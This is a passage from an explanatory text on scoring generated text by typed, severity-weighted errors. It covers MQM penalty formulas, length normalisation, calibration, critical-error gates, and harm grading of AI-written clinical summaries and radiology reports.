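Choshen and colleagues report each error type's rank rather than its weight, because the weights varied more and were hard to interpret. They also note that readers might judge a mistake harshly in academic writing but not in an email. Their method is further limited for long generated texts because readers can only be bothered by errors they notice. A reader who doesn't have the council's report won't be bothered by a wrong date in "The bridge will close on 13 March". Weights fitted to readers' reactions, including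 those in Hosking and colleagues' regression, are therefore more credible for language errors than for wrong facts or omissions.

### From short translations to long answers

A weight fitted to short translations may not suit a long answer. Kocmi and colleagues' two groups of annotators marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage, so most of their evidence concerns passages with one error or none, and very little concerns how people react to ten or twenty errors at once. In a long answer, the weights penalize twenty clumsy phrases by 20 points and three wrong facts by 15. The twenty phrases may be worse, but the translation data can't confirm it.

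Adding up penalties makes scores depend on length. Kocmi and colleagues observe that a passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and that repeating the passage would double the loss without changing the quality. Dividing by length would remove this effect, but in their data the number of major errors per word correlated less well with the ratings (−0.37) than the plain count did (−0.52). Raters of short passages seem to respond more to the number of errors than to their density. It is unknown whether this holds for an answer of two thousand words.

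The major level also covers a wider range of errors in long answers. In a translated sentence, most major errors are mistranslations that change the meaning. In a research report, an invented reference, a wrong total and a missing warning might all be major, and with a single weight they all count as equally bad. If a pilot shows that errors at one level differ greatly in their effects, evaluators may need to add a level, because adjusting the weight would still count those errors equally.

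Assigning numbers to severity levels also means assuming how far apart the levels are, because annotators' grades only rank errors and don't show how much worse a major error is than a minor one. Dou and colleagues tried multiplying the length of each error span by its severity level of 1, 2 or 3. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, and a four-word error at level 1 counts for more than a one-word error at level 3. The order of the models didn't change, although the results became less certain, so the severity levels mattered less here than the choice between counting words and counting spans.

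Weights of 1, 5 and 25 don't assume equal steps between severity levels, but adding them up still assumes that five minor errors are always as bad as one major error. Five clumsy phrases might not stop a resident from reaching the bridge on the right day, while one wrong date could. Choshen and colleagues make a similar assumption because their regression adds the effects of several errors in a sentence, and they suggest that future work try a less strict assumption.

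### Setting weights for a new task

Evaluators who can't rely on existing weights can derive their own in four steps.

1. **Write examples for each level.** The evaluators decide who will read the text and what for, and choose at least two examples for every level. Some categories should appear at several levels. For residents, for example, a wrong opening year could illustrate a minor error and a wrong closing date a major one, so that annotators don't treat every wrong fact as major. Pairs of examples just above and just below a boundary are especially useful.

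2. **Pilot the levels.** Several annotators grade the same errors separately and compare their reasons. If they can't reliably tell two levels apart, the evaluators should rewrite the definitions or merge the levels. Dou and colleagues left the mildest grammar errors out of all their analyses because annotators marked them so inconsistently. Including them would have lowered agreement on grammar errors to a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56.

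3. **Fit the weights.** Different people, who haven't seen the error marks, rate the same texts for the stated purpose. They need the source, or they will overlook wrong facts and omissions. The evaluators then estimate

   rating = b₀ − b₁ × (number of minor errors) − b₂ × (number of major errors)

If the minor weight is set to 1, the major weight is b₂/b₁. Some of the texts should have many minor errors and no major ones, because otherwise the data can't show how many minor errors lower a rating as much as one major error. A more direct test is to insert one error of a known level into a good text and measure how far the rating falls. Kocmi and colleagues inserted nonsense phrases to check whether annotators were paying attention, and the average rating fell from 79.5 to 52.6.

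4. **Change the weights and see what happens to the ranking.** Suppose that one text has m₁ minor and M₁ major errors, and another has m₂ and M₂. If a minor error costs 1 point, the two totals are equal when the major weight is

   w = (m₁ − m₂) / (M₂ − M₁)

   If w is positive, the winner changes there. If it is zero or negative, one text wins at every positive major weight.

With the residents' grades, A and B each have two minor errors, but A has more major errors, so B wins at any major weight above zero. With the councillor's grades, A and B tie when the major weight is 3.

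| Major weight | Summary A, councillor's grades | Summary B, councillor's grades | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | B |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | Tie |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | A |
| 10 | 14 | 21 | A |

If the councillor's evaluators think any weight from 2 to 10 is defensible, they can't claim A is better without justifying a weight above 3. They could try to narrow the range by collecting more ratings, or report that the result depends on the weight. Either way, they should publish the number of errors at each level next to the total, so that a reader who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the scores without re-annotating the summaries.

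## Turning typed errors into one score

With the residents' grades, Summary B has the lower penalty total whether A's wrong date counts once or twice. But A is twice as long as B, and MQM's standard formulas divide the penalty by length, which can change which summary scores better.

### From the error list to a raw score

The MQM Council is the volunteer group that develops the framework. In its 2024 paper, Lommel and colleagues calculate a basic score in three steps:

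1. **Penalty total:** multiply each error's severity weight by its category weight, and add up the results.
2. **Penalty per word:** divide the penalty total by the number of words evaluated.
3. **Raw score:** 100 × (1 − penalty per word).

*Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a tutorial for a scoring tool, gives an example of how severity and category weights combine. Three minor errors in a category with a weight of 1 add 3 penalty points, and seven in another such category add 7. Two major errors in a category with a weight of 2 add 20. The total penalty is 30 points, two thirds of which comes from the two major errors.

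The table applies the three steps to the bridge summaries, using the residents' grades and a weight of 1 for every category.

| | Words | Penalty total | Penalty per word | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A, date counted once | 200 | 12 | 0.06 | 94 |
| Summary A, date counted twice | 200 | 17 | 0.085 | 91.5 |
| Summary B | 100 | 7 | 0.07 | 93 |

On the raw score, A wins if the date error counts once and B wins if it counts twice, so the result depends on the rule for repeated errors.

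The raw score is only loosely the share of the text that is free of errors, which is how Lommel and colleagues describe it. A major error counts as five wrong words and a critical error as 25, however long the span is, so a score of 94 doesn't mean that 94% of A's words are correct.

### Which words to count

The draft translation standard that Lommel and colleagues cite usually divides the error total by the number of words in the source. Two translations of the same text then have the same divisor, so the division can't change which one scores better. Other schemes divide by the length of the output, as does *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a competition to predict translation quality (which also gives critical errors a weight of 10 instead of 25). The choice of divisor makes little difference when the translations are about equally long.

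The choice of which length to divide by makes a large difference for summaries and chatbot answers, whose length often depends on the system. If evaluators divided both penalty totals by the length of the council's report, B would win, as it does on totals alone. If they divide by the length of each summary, B can overtake A's 94 by adding 17 harmless words that tell the reader nothing new, because 7 points over 117 words gives a raw score of 94.02.

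Dividing by summary length also changes how much an omission lowers the score. Omitting the ambulance diversion lowers A's raw score by 2.5 points and B's by 5, although residents lose the same information. It therefore seems fairer to compare penalty totals when texts answer the same request, and to mark padding as a separate error. Dividing by length is more useful for estimating how often a system makes errors across jobs of different sizes.

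### Calibrating the score to a pass mark

Raw scores tend to bunch up near 100, and the pass mark depends on the kind of text. Lommel and colleagues give the example of a client who accepts 5 penalty points per thousand words in legal translations (a raw score of 99.5) and another who accepts 28 in technical help that users write for one another (97.2). Calibration stretches the scale so that both can have the same pass mark.

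Evaluators first choose three values:

- R, the reference word count, usually 1,000
- T, the acceptable penalty points, which is the most that a text of R words can have and still pass
- p, the passing threshold, which is the score that a text with exactly T points should receive

They then calculate

N = penalty total × R / words evaluated

calibrated score = 100 − N × (100 − p) / T

In one of the paper's examples, T is 20 and p is 85, so each penalty point per thousand words lowers the score by 0.75. A translation with 15.6 penalty points per thousand words loses 11.7 and scores 88.3, which is a pass. Its raw score would be 98.44, which looks nearly perfect even though the translation has most of the 20 penalty points allowed per thousand words.

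With the same settings, and the date counted once, A gets 55 and B gets 47.5, so both fail. If the council accepted 65 points per thousand words, A would pass with 86.2 and B would narrowly fail with 83.8. Calibration changes A's verdict but not the order of the two texts, because it rescales both scores in the same way.

People's judgment determines how many penalty points are acceptable. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation whose evaluators had marked errors for years but decided separately whether each translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors failed and some with twenty passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, tried several sets of weights to match it, and tested the best set on live work. It therefore fitted its error scores to the kind of overall judgment that error lists are meant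 to make explicit.

A threshold also depends on who marks the errors. Kocmi and colleagues compared their MQM annotations with WMT's, which had seven times as many errors per segment. They attribute the difference mainly to the annotators. If the lenient group had set the threshold, almost everything the strict group marked would have failed.

### Adding, sampling and scaling

Errors can make each other worse, but the penalty total counts each one as if its harm were independent of the others. If a summary gives the wrong closing date and the wrong date for the meeting where residents could ask about it, the residents lose a chance to discover the first mistake.

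Evaluators who score a sample and apply the result to the whole text also assume that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Lommel and colleagues say that people always make these assumptions and that neither is true of texts in general. A report may have sound opening pages and invented references at the end, so a sample from the beginning would give the report too high a score. Summary A's two wrong dates probably come from one misreading, so they are weaker evidence of a careless summarizer than two unrelated mistakes would be.

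Both the raw and the calibrated formula also allow errors in proportion to length. If a one-page text is allowed one major error, a seven-page text is allowed seven.

### The case for a logarithmic tolerance

A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its evaluators disagreed with this rule. They thought one major mistranslation was enough to fail a single page, but that three or four were enough to fail seven pages. The proportional formula therefore scored short samples too harshly and long samples too leniently.

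The researchers then asked quality specialists how many errors they would accept in samples of several sizes. In all the surveys, the acceptable number rose more and more slowly as samples got longer, fitting a logarithmic curve. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have met a few errors become more alert to the next ones and start to feel that the text has too many.

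One suitable curve is

E(x) = a × ln(1 + bx)

where x is the length and E(x) is the number of errors that evaluators will accept. Two answers are enough to fix a and b. If the buyer accepts 1 major error in one page and about 3.5 in seven, b is about 0.6 and a about 2.1. A twenty-page text may then have five or six major errors, not twenty. To get a score, evaluators can replace the proportional allowance in the calibrated formula with this one:

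score = 100 − (100 − p) × penalty total / E(x)

with E(x) converted to penalty points, at 5 per major error.

With 250 words a page and a passing threshold of 90, a proportional allowance of one major error per page gives A a score of 70 and B a score of 65. The buyer's curve gives A about 71 and B about 69, and B would score higher than A if the curve bent about twice as sharply. The logarithmic score therefore lies between a comparison of totals and a comparison per word.

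The evidence for the curve comes mostly from practitioners saying what they would accept. Lommel and colleagues found that quality managers tended to calculate a proportional answer, so they recommend asking managers who don't know the linear formula well, or telling managers not to scale up from the standard sample. These steps may remove a habit that hides managers' real reactions, but they could also steer managers towards the expected curve. A stronger test would have people read texts of different lengths with known errors and decide which texts pass.

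The follow-up study *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (2025) adds support from psychology, including the Weber–Fechner law, under which a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. The law supports the curve if each extra page feels smaller than the last, because readers would allow fewer extra errors for each page than for the one before. But if each extra error also feels smaller than the last, readers should become more forgiving, which is the opposite of priming.

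Even if the curve describes readers' impressions correctly, it may not describe harm, because the tenth wrong dose in a long document can injure someone as badly as the first. An allowance based on impressions suits errors that mainly annoy readers, but dangerous errors need a limit based on their consequences.

### Samples too short to score

Lommel and colleagues use statistical quality control for very short samples, linear scoring for medium ones and the logarithmic model for samples above about 5,000 words, although the logarithmic model also works for medium ones. Statistical quality control comes from factories, where inspectors judge a large batch by checking a few items. It estimates the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one, and doesn't give the text a quality score.

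Scores from short samples can vary widely by chance. Suppose a translator makes one major error per 250 words on average, and the errors are independent. A 250-word sample has a 37% chance of containing no major errors and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The same translator could easily get a raw score of 100 on one sample and 96 on the next.

The exact limit is less clear. Lommel and colleagues accept linear scoring from about 300 words, but place the boundary at about 500 in their chart. They also cite earlier work in which scores became stable only above 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, and say a linear formula calibrated for 2,000 words is already wrong at 1,000 and 5,000. For shorter texts, they point to the American Translators Association's certification exam, in which candidates translate two different pages and two reviewers mark each page.

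Complete texts such as A and B don't have this sampling problem, but one disputed grade can still change the winner. If the missing reason for the closure were graded major instead of minor, B's raw score would fall from 93 to 89, and A would win with 91.5 even with the date counted twice.

Lommel and colleagues conclude that scores for single segments make no sense. That seems right for a decision about one sentence, but it goes too far for comparisons of systems. Random errors largely cancel out across thousands of segment scores, although errors that always favour one kind of text do not.

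### Length bias in automatic scores

The formulas start from a finished list of errors, but the length of the text can affect which errors are listed. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on automatic metrics that estimate translation quality without a reference translation. They took professionally edited translations from English into ten languages, which they assumed to be free of errors, and lengthened the passages from one segment to five. Scores should have stayed about the same, since the added text was correct too.

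All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. The drop ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale that deducts 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one. The editors may have missed a few real imperfections in the longer passages, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these couldn't account for drops of that size.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations with the same content but different wording, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had judged equally good. The metrics trained on human scores mostly favored the shorter version, by an average across languages of up to 60% to 40%. A prompted Gemini model favored the longer version in about 58% of pairs. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same systems differently just because one system is wordier.

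The training data for the metric MetricX-24 contained few long passages without errors, so the metric learned to predict errors in long texts. Zhang and colleagues trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied the prediction by the length. This reduced the bias in passages of more than three segments. The result supports dividing by length during training, but it doesn't show that a per-word score is the best measure of quality, because the researchers still judged the metric by its agreement with ordinary MQM scores.

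By contrast, Domhan and Zhu (2025) found in *Same evaluation, more tokens* that language models asked to list errors marked fewer of them, and ranked translation systems less accurately, when the texts were longer. The two findings are compatible, since a model can mark a few nonexistent errors in a long clean text and miss many real ones in a long faulty text. Dividing by length doesn't solve either problem. If a model marks ten errors in a short text but only twelve in a text five times as long with the same error rate, the per-word score makes the long text look much better. Domhan and Zhu largely removed the effect by having the model judge one sentence at a time, and also by training it for the task.

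### Floors and averages

A raw score can fall below zero. One critical error in a ten-word sentence costs 25 points over 10 words, which gives −150. Kocmi and colleagues note that having no lower limit makes such scores difficult to model and compare. Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026), in *LQM*, a framework they tested on Arabic dialects, therefore replace negative scores with zero:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − penalty total / words))

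With MQM's default weights and a floor of zero, a critical error in any sentence of up to 25 words reduces its score to zero. The floor keeps one very bad sentence from dominating an average, but it also hides differences between bad translations, because a twenty-word sentence gets zero whether it has one critical error or three.

The result also depends on whether evaluators apply the floor before or after combining sentences. Suppose a text has two ten-word sentences, one perfect and one with a critical error. If evaluators apply the floor to each sentence's score and then take the average, the text gets 50. If they add up the penalties and the words first, it gets −25, which the floor raises to zero.

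In Magdy and colleagues' results, the Arabic model Fanar-9B scored 78.32 when translating from English into Emirati Arabic but only 6.46 into Moroccan Arabic. With an average as low as 6.46, many sentences have probably received the minimum score, so a better model could make far fewer errors without scoring much higher.

Evaluators also have to combine the error lists of different annotators. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) describes the usual MQM practice in research, which is to average the annotators' penalty totals for each segment. This reduces the influence of one unusually strict or lenient annotator. But if only one of three annotators notices a major error, its penalty drops from 5 points to 1.7, even though an error that is hard to spot isn't necessarily less serious. Readers may be more likely to believe an error that most annotators missed.

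Annotators can instead agree on a single list of errors. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had at least two specialists mark each translation and then meet to settle every difference. A real error then keeps its full weight even if only one specialist found it. But this method takes more time, and the final score doesn't show how much the specialists disagreed.

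### Failing a text for one critical error

Lommel and colleagues say that in many systems, a single critical error fails the whole text. Rubrics sometimes have a similar rule, and Zainaldin and colleagues compared results with and without one. They had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models from 2025 translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Ten passages came from a theoretical work that had English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that had none.

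The researchers used the raw score with the same default weights. They counted 95 or more as a high pass, 87 to 95 as a low pass and anything lower as a fail. They chose these limits after looking at the scores. In a second version, any critical error also meant a fail.

| | Failures by score alone | Failures with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical work, 30 translations | 1 | 4 |
| Drug recipes, 30 translations | 11 | 17 |

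The gate also changed the comparison between models. On the drug recipes, five of ChatGPT's ten translations failed by score alone, as did three of Claude's. With the gate, six failed for each model. Ten translations per model are too few to rank them.

Zainaldin and colleagues think the gate suits readers who can't check a translation against the Greek. An expert who can find and correct an isolated mistake may prefer the score alone. The same reasoning favors the gate for a summary written for the public, but not necessarily for a draft going to an editor.

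None of the high passes contained a critical error, so the gate didn't affect them. This follows from how the score is calculated for short passages. One critical error takes about 8 points off a 300-word translation, so it can't score above 92. In a 2,000-word text, the same error takes off only 1.25 points, so the text could still score 98.75. A gate therefore makes the most difference in long texts, where dividing by length makes the penalty for a critical error very small.

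Longer texts are more likely to fail a gate. If each page has a 2% chance of containing a critical error, about 64% of fifty-page reports will fail. Under a gate, rating an error as critical rather than major can also determine whether a text fails, although Freitag and colleagues considered that distinction too subjective to use.

If the council's evaluators treated the missing ambulance diversion as critical, both bridge summaries would fail. A's raw score would be 84 and B's 73, with the date counted once. An engineer would still want those scores, because a gate fails a text that needs one correction just as it fails a text that needs to be rewritten. On the hardest drug recipe, Gemini scored 65.8 with four critical errors and ChatGPT scored 0 with thirteen, but both fail the gate.

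### What a single score can hide

An average score can misrepresent a set of texts. The translations of the drug recipes averaged 79.9, but most passages scored much higher. Two passages full of rare ingredient names lowered the average, which was 91.4 without them. A historian who saw only the 79.9 might expect every page to be mediocre, when most are fairly good and a few are unusable.

Error counts can be equally misleading. The drug recipes had 1.6 times as many errors as the theoretical work but more than eleven times as many critical errors (57 versus 5). With the default weights, critical errors account for 78% of the penalty points for the drug recipes and 32% for the theoretical work. The weighted score reflects this difference in severity much better than the error count does.

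A total can also improve while the most important category gets worse. Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, had language models revise their own translations of literary texts. When DeepSeek-V3 was given a general instruction to improve its translations, the overall score rose by 3.6 points and fluency by 2.6, but accuracy fell by 0.2. An automatic judge produced these scores, and a change of 0.2 may be noise. But a separate human evaluation also found that revision mainly improved fluency, so the higher total is not evidence of fewer mistranslations.

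The total score may not depend on the types of errors found. Magdy and colleagues found that MQM's "mistranslation" category contained 60% of the errors in their Arabic data. Their typology splits many of these into more specific categories, such as using the wrong dialect. But every category has a weight of 1, so moving an error from one category to another doesn't change the score.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, argues that even models with the same error rate can differ in how serious their errors are. The study asked 21 open-weight models 10,000 questions, many of them designed to provoke invented answers, and graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication) in half-point steps. It then described each model's serious errors with an equation that seismologists use for earthquakes:

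log₁₀ N = a − bm

where N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m. A low b means that serious errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral. According to the fitted curves, each additional point of severity makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

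This is a preprint by a single author, and its measurements are fragile. Pairs of language models did most of the grading and agreed only modestly. Their averaged grades had a reliability of 0.545, where 1 is perfect. When the nine severity levels were reduced to five, the new ranking of models by b had little relation to the old one, with a correlation of only 0.16. The main result is that 85 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different values of b when people did the grading. However, people graded only 519 answers from 15 models, which make 105 pairs, so it is unclear how the study arrived at 210.

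Even without the earthquake equation, the Galen translations also show that the number and the severity of errors can differ greatly. When evaluators use only three or four severity levels, the number of errors at each level is easier to interpret than a fitted slope.

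## Grading errors in medical text by harm

Medical evaluators grade an error by what it could do to the patient, because the same mistake can be more dangerous in one text than in another. A mistranslated dose in one of Galen's recipes misleads a historian, but in a discharge summary, which tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital, it could lead to an overdose. Evaluators consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether a clinician would catch the error first.

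### Harm scales

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, graded errors on a scale adapted from one by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

| Grade | Potential harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Distress or inconvenience, such as mild, passing pain |
| 2 | A need for additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary injury |
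| 4 | Permanent harm, including greater susceptibility to disease |
| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The agency's scale grades harm that patients have suffered. Williams and colleagues changed it to grade potential harm, which suits summaries that nobody has used to treat a patient. Grades 4 and 5 overlap because the full wording of both includes lifelong injury.

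The scale also has no place for likelihood. Someone who relies on Summary B and waits for an ambulance could die because of the extra nine minutes, so the missing diversion qualifies for a 7. But very few readers will ever be in that position. An evaluator who takes "potential" literally would choose 7, while one who allows for the odds might choose 1 or 2, although they agree about the facts. In principle, evaluators could calculate

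expected harm = P(nobody catches the error) × P(harm, if nobody catches it) × size of the harm

The size of the harm would have to be measured in a real quantity, such as days of illness, because the grades only rank harms. Evaluators will seldom know either probability, but recording a rough estimate of each in a separate field would show what two graders disagree about.

How serious an error is has little to do with how easily a clinician can catch it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI-written chart summaries. One physician noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, while a cardiology note described it as severe. A doctor who read only the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

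Even doctors whose job is to correct a draft can miss errors. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a trial on 100 hospital admissions in which residents (doctors in training) edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The residents may have trusted the polished text too much. An evaluator who lowers an error's severity grade because "the doctor will notice" therefore needs evidence that doctors notice errors of that kind.

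Simpler scales are based on what a clinician would do. An error is major, or clinically significant, if it would change the diagnosis, treatment or follow-up, and minor otherwise. Urgency tiers grade a finding by how soon someone has to act on it. Doctors can probably judge both more easily than the chance of injury, because they know what action a finding calls for. But the major level covers any change of treatment, whether trivial or fatal.

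### Inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions

Most clinical studies sort errors into three categories, but they draw the boundaries differently. Williams and colleagues define an inaccuracy as a statement that contradicts the doctor's note or is otherwise untrue. A hallucination is invented information whose correct value doesn't appear in the note, such as an appointment with a neurologist that nobody had mentioned. An omission is any missing information that the reviewer considers relevant.

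Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward*, instead count direct contradictions of the patient's data as fabrications. They classify mishandled details, such as wrong dates and laboratory results attributed to the wrong test, as inaccuracies. If a summary reported a negative examination as positive, Williams and colleagues would record an inaccuracy and Zhu and colleagues a fabrication. The two studies' rates of invented content are therefore not comparable.

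Categories can also describe an error's consequence. *Beyond Report Imitation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors in ultrasound reports as missed diagnosis, misdiagnosis and overdiagnosis. These categories reflect harm more closely, but a missed diagnosis could still involve a harmless cyst or a cancer.

Omissions tend to outnumber hallucinations. Asgari and others (2025) developed CREOLA, a framework for assessing the safety of AI-written clinical summaries, and applied it to 450 clinical notes. Kahl and colleagues cite the study as finding a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They don't give the denominators, which matter because a hallucination rate is normally a share of the summary's content and an omission rate a share of the source's. The source is usually much longer, so the ratio of omissions to hallucinations may be higher than the ratio of the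 two rates.

In Kahl and colleagues' study, physicians commented on missing information 46 times and on hallucinations or other false information five times. These counts cover only what the physicians noticed. The tool used a GPT-4 model from March 2023 that could read only a few notes at once, so current tools may omit less.

### Emergency, discharge and ward-round records

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department that ended in discharge. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary against the doctor's note. GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy in 10% of cases, a hallucination in 42% and an omission in 47%, while a third had no errors. The most common omissions were findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur.

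A senior emergency physician then graded the potential harm of every GPT-4 error. The mean was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors got a 4 or higher. Two were omissions graded 4. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and another left out a patient's eye pressure. The worst error, graded 6, was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Yet hallucinations had the lowest mean harm of the three categories, at 0.42, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies.

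Only one physician assigned these grades, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. The notes also had gaps where a program had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 filled them in. This accounts for 15 of the 48 hallucinations the study lists, and for the invented stroke. With complete notes, the model would probably have invented less.

A low mean harm per error is weak evidence that a document is safe, because the document can contain many errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries by physicians and a model for 100 hospital stays of three to six days. The mean harm per error was almost identical, at 1.35 for the model and 1.34 for physicians. But the model's summaries averaged more errors, 2.91 compared with 1.82 for physicians, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The harm score for the whole summary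 was 0.84 for the model and 0.36 for physicians, a statistically significant difference, though both scores are low.

The bridge summaries show how averaging harm scores across errors can mislead. Suppose an evaluator gives the missing ambulance diversion a 7, each mention of the wrong date a 1 for inconvenience, and every other error a 0. A's five errors then average 1.8 and B's three average 2.3. A looks safer because its harmless errors lower the mean, although it has the same dangerous omission as B and also gets the date wrong.

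Zhu and colleagues studied 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5.1 each read a patient's earlier notes and wrote the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three senior emergency physicians compared these records with the real ones without knowing who had written which.

| | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies per record | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
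| Omissions per record | 0.68 | 1.45 | 1.62 |
| Fabrications per record | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Mean harm score, 0 to 7 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Records with a harm score of 4 or more | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The models left out more than twice as much as the physicians but did not fabricate significantly more. The physicians' fabrications included listing blood pressure drugs that the patient never received. The physicians also confused milligrams with grams, an inaccuracy which could be fatal, though a pharmacist might well catch it. DeepSeek's records had nearly twice as many errors as the physicians' but got the highest quality score, 24.14 out of 25 compared with 23.86 for the physicians. Its lists of alternative diagnoses and its forecasts of the patient's recovery impressed the evaluators.

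The paper's conclusions about harm don't follow from these figures. It reports no significant difference in mean harm (F = 0.97, P = .38) but a significant difference in the number of high-harm records (P = .02). Recalculating both tests from the published means, standard deviations and counts gives the opposite results. For mean harm, F is about 12.6, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For high-harm records, P is about .16, so the counts of 8, 5 and 2 could easily differ by chance. The same check supports the paper's results for omissions and fabrications.

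### Radiology reports and the first metrics

Radiology reports suit automatic grading because they are mostly lists of findings, and doctors already rank findings by urgency. ReXVal (Yu and others, 2023) provided the data for much of this work. It pairs each of 50 chest X-ray reports with four reports on other patients, which stand in for a machine's drafts. Six radiologists counted the errors in every draft and marked each as clinically significant or insignificant. There are six categories:

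- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
- a missing change since an earlier scan

GREEN (Ostmeier and others, 2024) has a language model look for errors in these categories, describe each one and count the significant ones. Every significant error has the same weight, so missing a collapsed lung that could kill within the hour counts as much as missing a nodule that needs another scan in six months.

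### CRIMSON's weights

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz et al., 2026) replaces the two levels with four. The language model GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from the reference report and the draft, and weights each one using guidelines written with chest radiologists.

| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax, where air trapped in the chest compresses the lungs and heart |
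| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | A lung nodule |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | An extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Hardened arteries at 75 |

The weight depends on the patient. Hardened arteries at 25 could be actionable. If both reports mention a finding but the draft gets a detail wrong, the error is significant or negligible. A significant one, such as the wrong lung, adds 0.5 to that finding's penalty, and a negligible one adds 0. For a finding with weight w and total penalty a, the draft earns

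credit = w × w / (w + a)

Let C be the total credit, F the summed weights of the false findings and W the summed weights of the findings in the reference. The score is

S = (C − F) / W

A missing finding earns no credit but still counts in W. If S is negative, the final score is −A / (1 + A), where A = F − C, so it can approach −1 but never reach it. A report with no abnormal findings scores 0 if the patient has some and 1 if the patient has none.

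Suppose the reference describes a tension pneumothorax (weight 1) and fluid around a lung (0.5). The draft puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side, leaves out the fluid and invents a nodule (0.5). The draft gets 1 × 1/1.5, or 0.67, for the pneumothorax, and its score S is (0.67 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.11. This is slightly better than the score of a report that says the chest is normal.

Baharoon and colleagues argue that this kind of partial credit is justified because the draft still points a radiologist to the right problem. That is reasonable when a radiologist will check the draft against the image. If nobody checks it, a doctor could insert a drain into the healthy side, so two thirds of the credit would be far too generous.

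On ReXVal, CRIMSON's final score had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 to 0.71 with the radiologists' counts of significant errors, depending on which of the four drafts was tested. A plain count of the errors CRIMSON found correlated more closely (0.72 to 0.74), and weighting that count by severity raised the correlation further (0.77 to 0.80). GREEN's plain count (0.71 to 0.80) also beat CRIMSON's final score on every draft. This comparison favours counts, because the radiologists' target was itself a count and gave no credit for correct findings.

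The same team built two further tests, RadJudge and RadPref. RadJudge has 30 cases where three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank the drafts. CRIMSON ranked all 30 correctly, and GREEN, the next best metric, got 10 right. A high score was likely because the cases test the principles CRIMSON was designed around, such as ignoring normal findings. In RadPref, three radiologists rated two drafts for each of 100 reports, and CRIMSON also matched their preferences best.

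CRIMSON has done less well when tested by other researchers. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, ran GREEN and CRIMSON with three other language models. GREEN agreed better with radiologists on a chest X-ray dataset and on one covering nine types of scan. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tau on the X-rays was 0.33 for GREEN and 0.26 for CRIMSON. CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays and GPT-5.2, which may explain part of the gap.

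### RadMatch's urgency tiers

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, count errors above an urgency threshold. Their metric works in three stages:

1. A language model splits each report into findings, including normal ones, and labels each as critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. It matches findings in the draft to findings in the reference that concern the same thing, even if they disagree about it.
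3. Fixed rules and the model compare each match on ten attributes, such as side, size and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's care.

A missing finding normally counts as an error, as does an unsupported abnormality or a match with a major difference. Each error takes the highest tier of the findings involved, so writing "no fluid in the lungs" when there is fluid counts at the tier of the fluid. The main score is

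sER = number of errors whose tier is critical, urgent or notable

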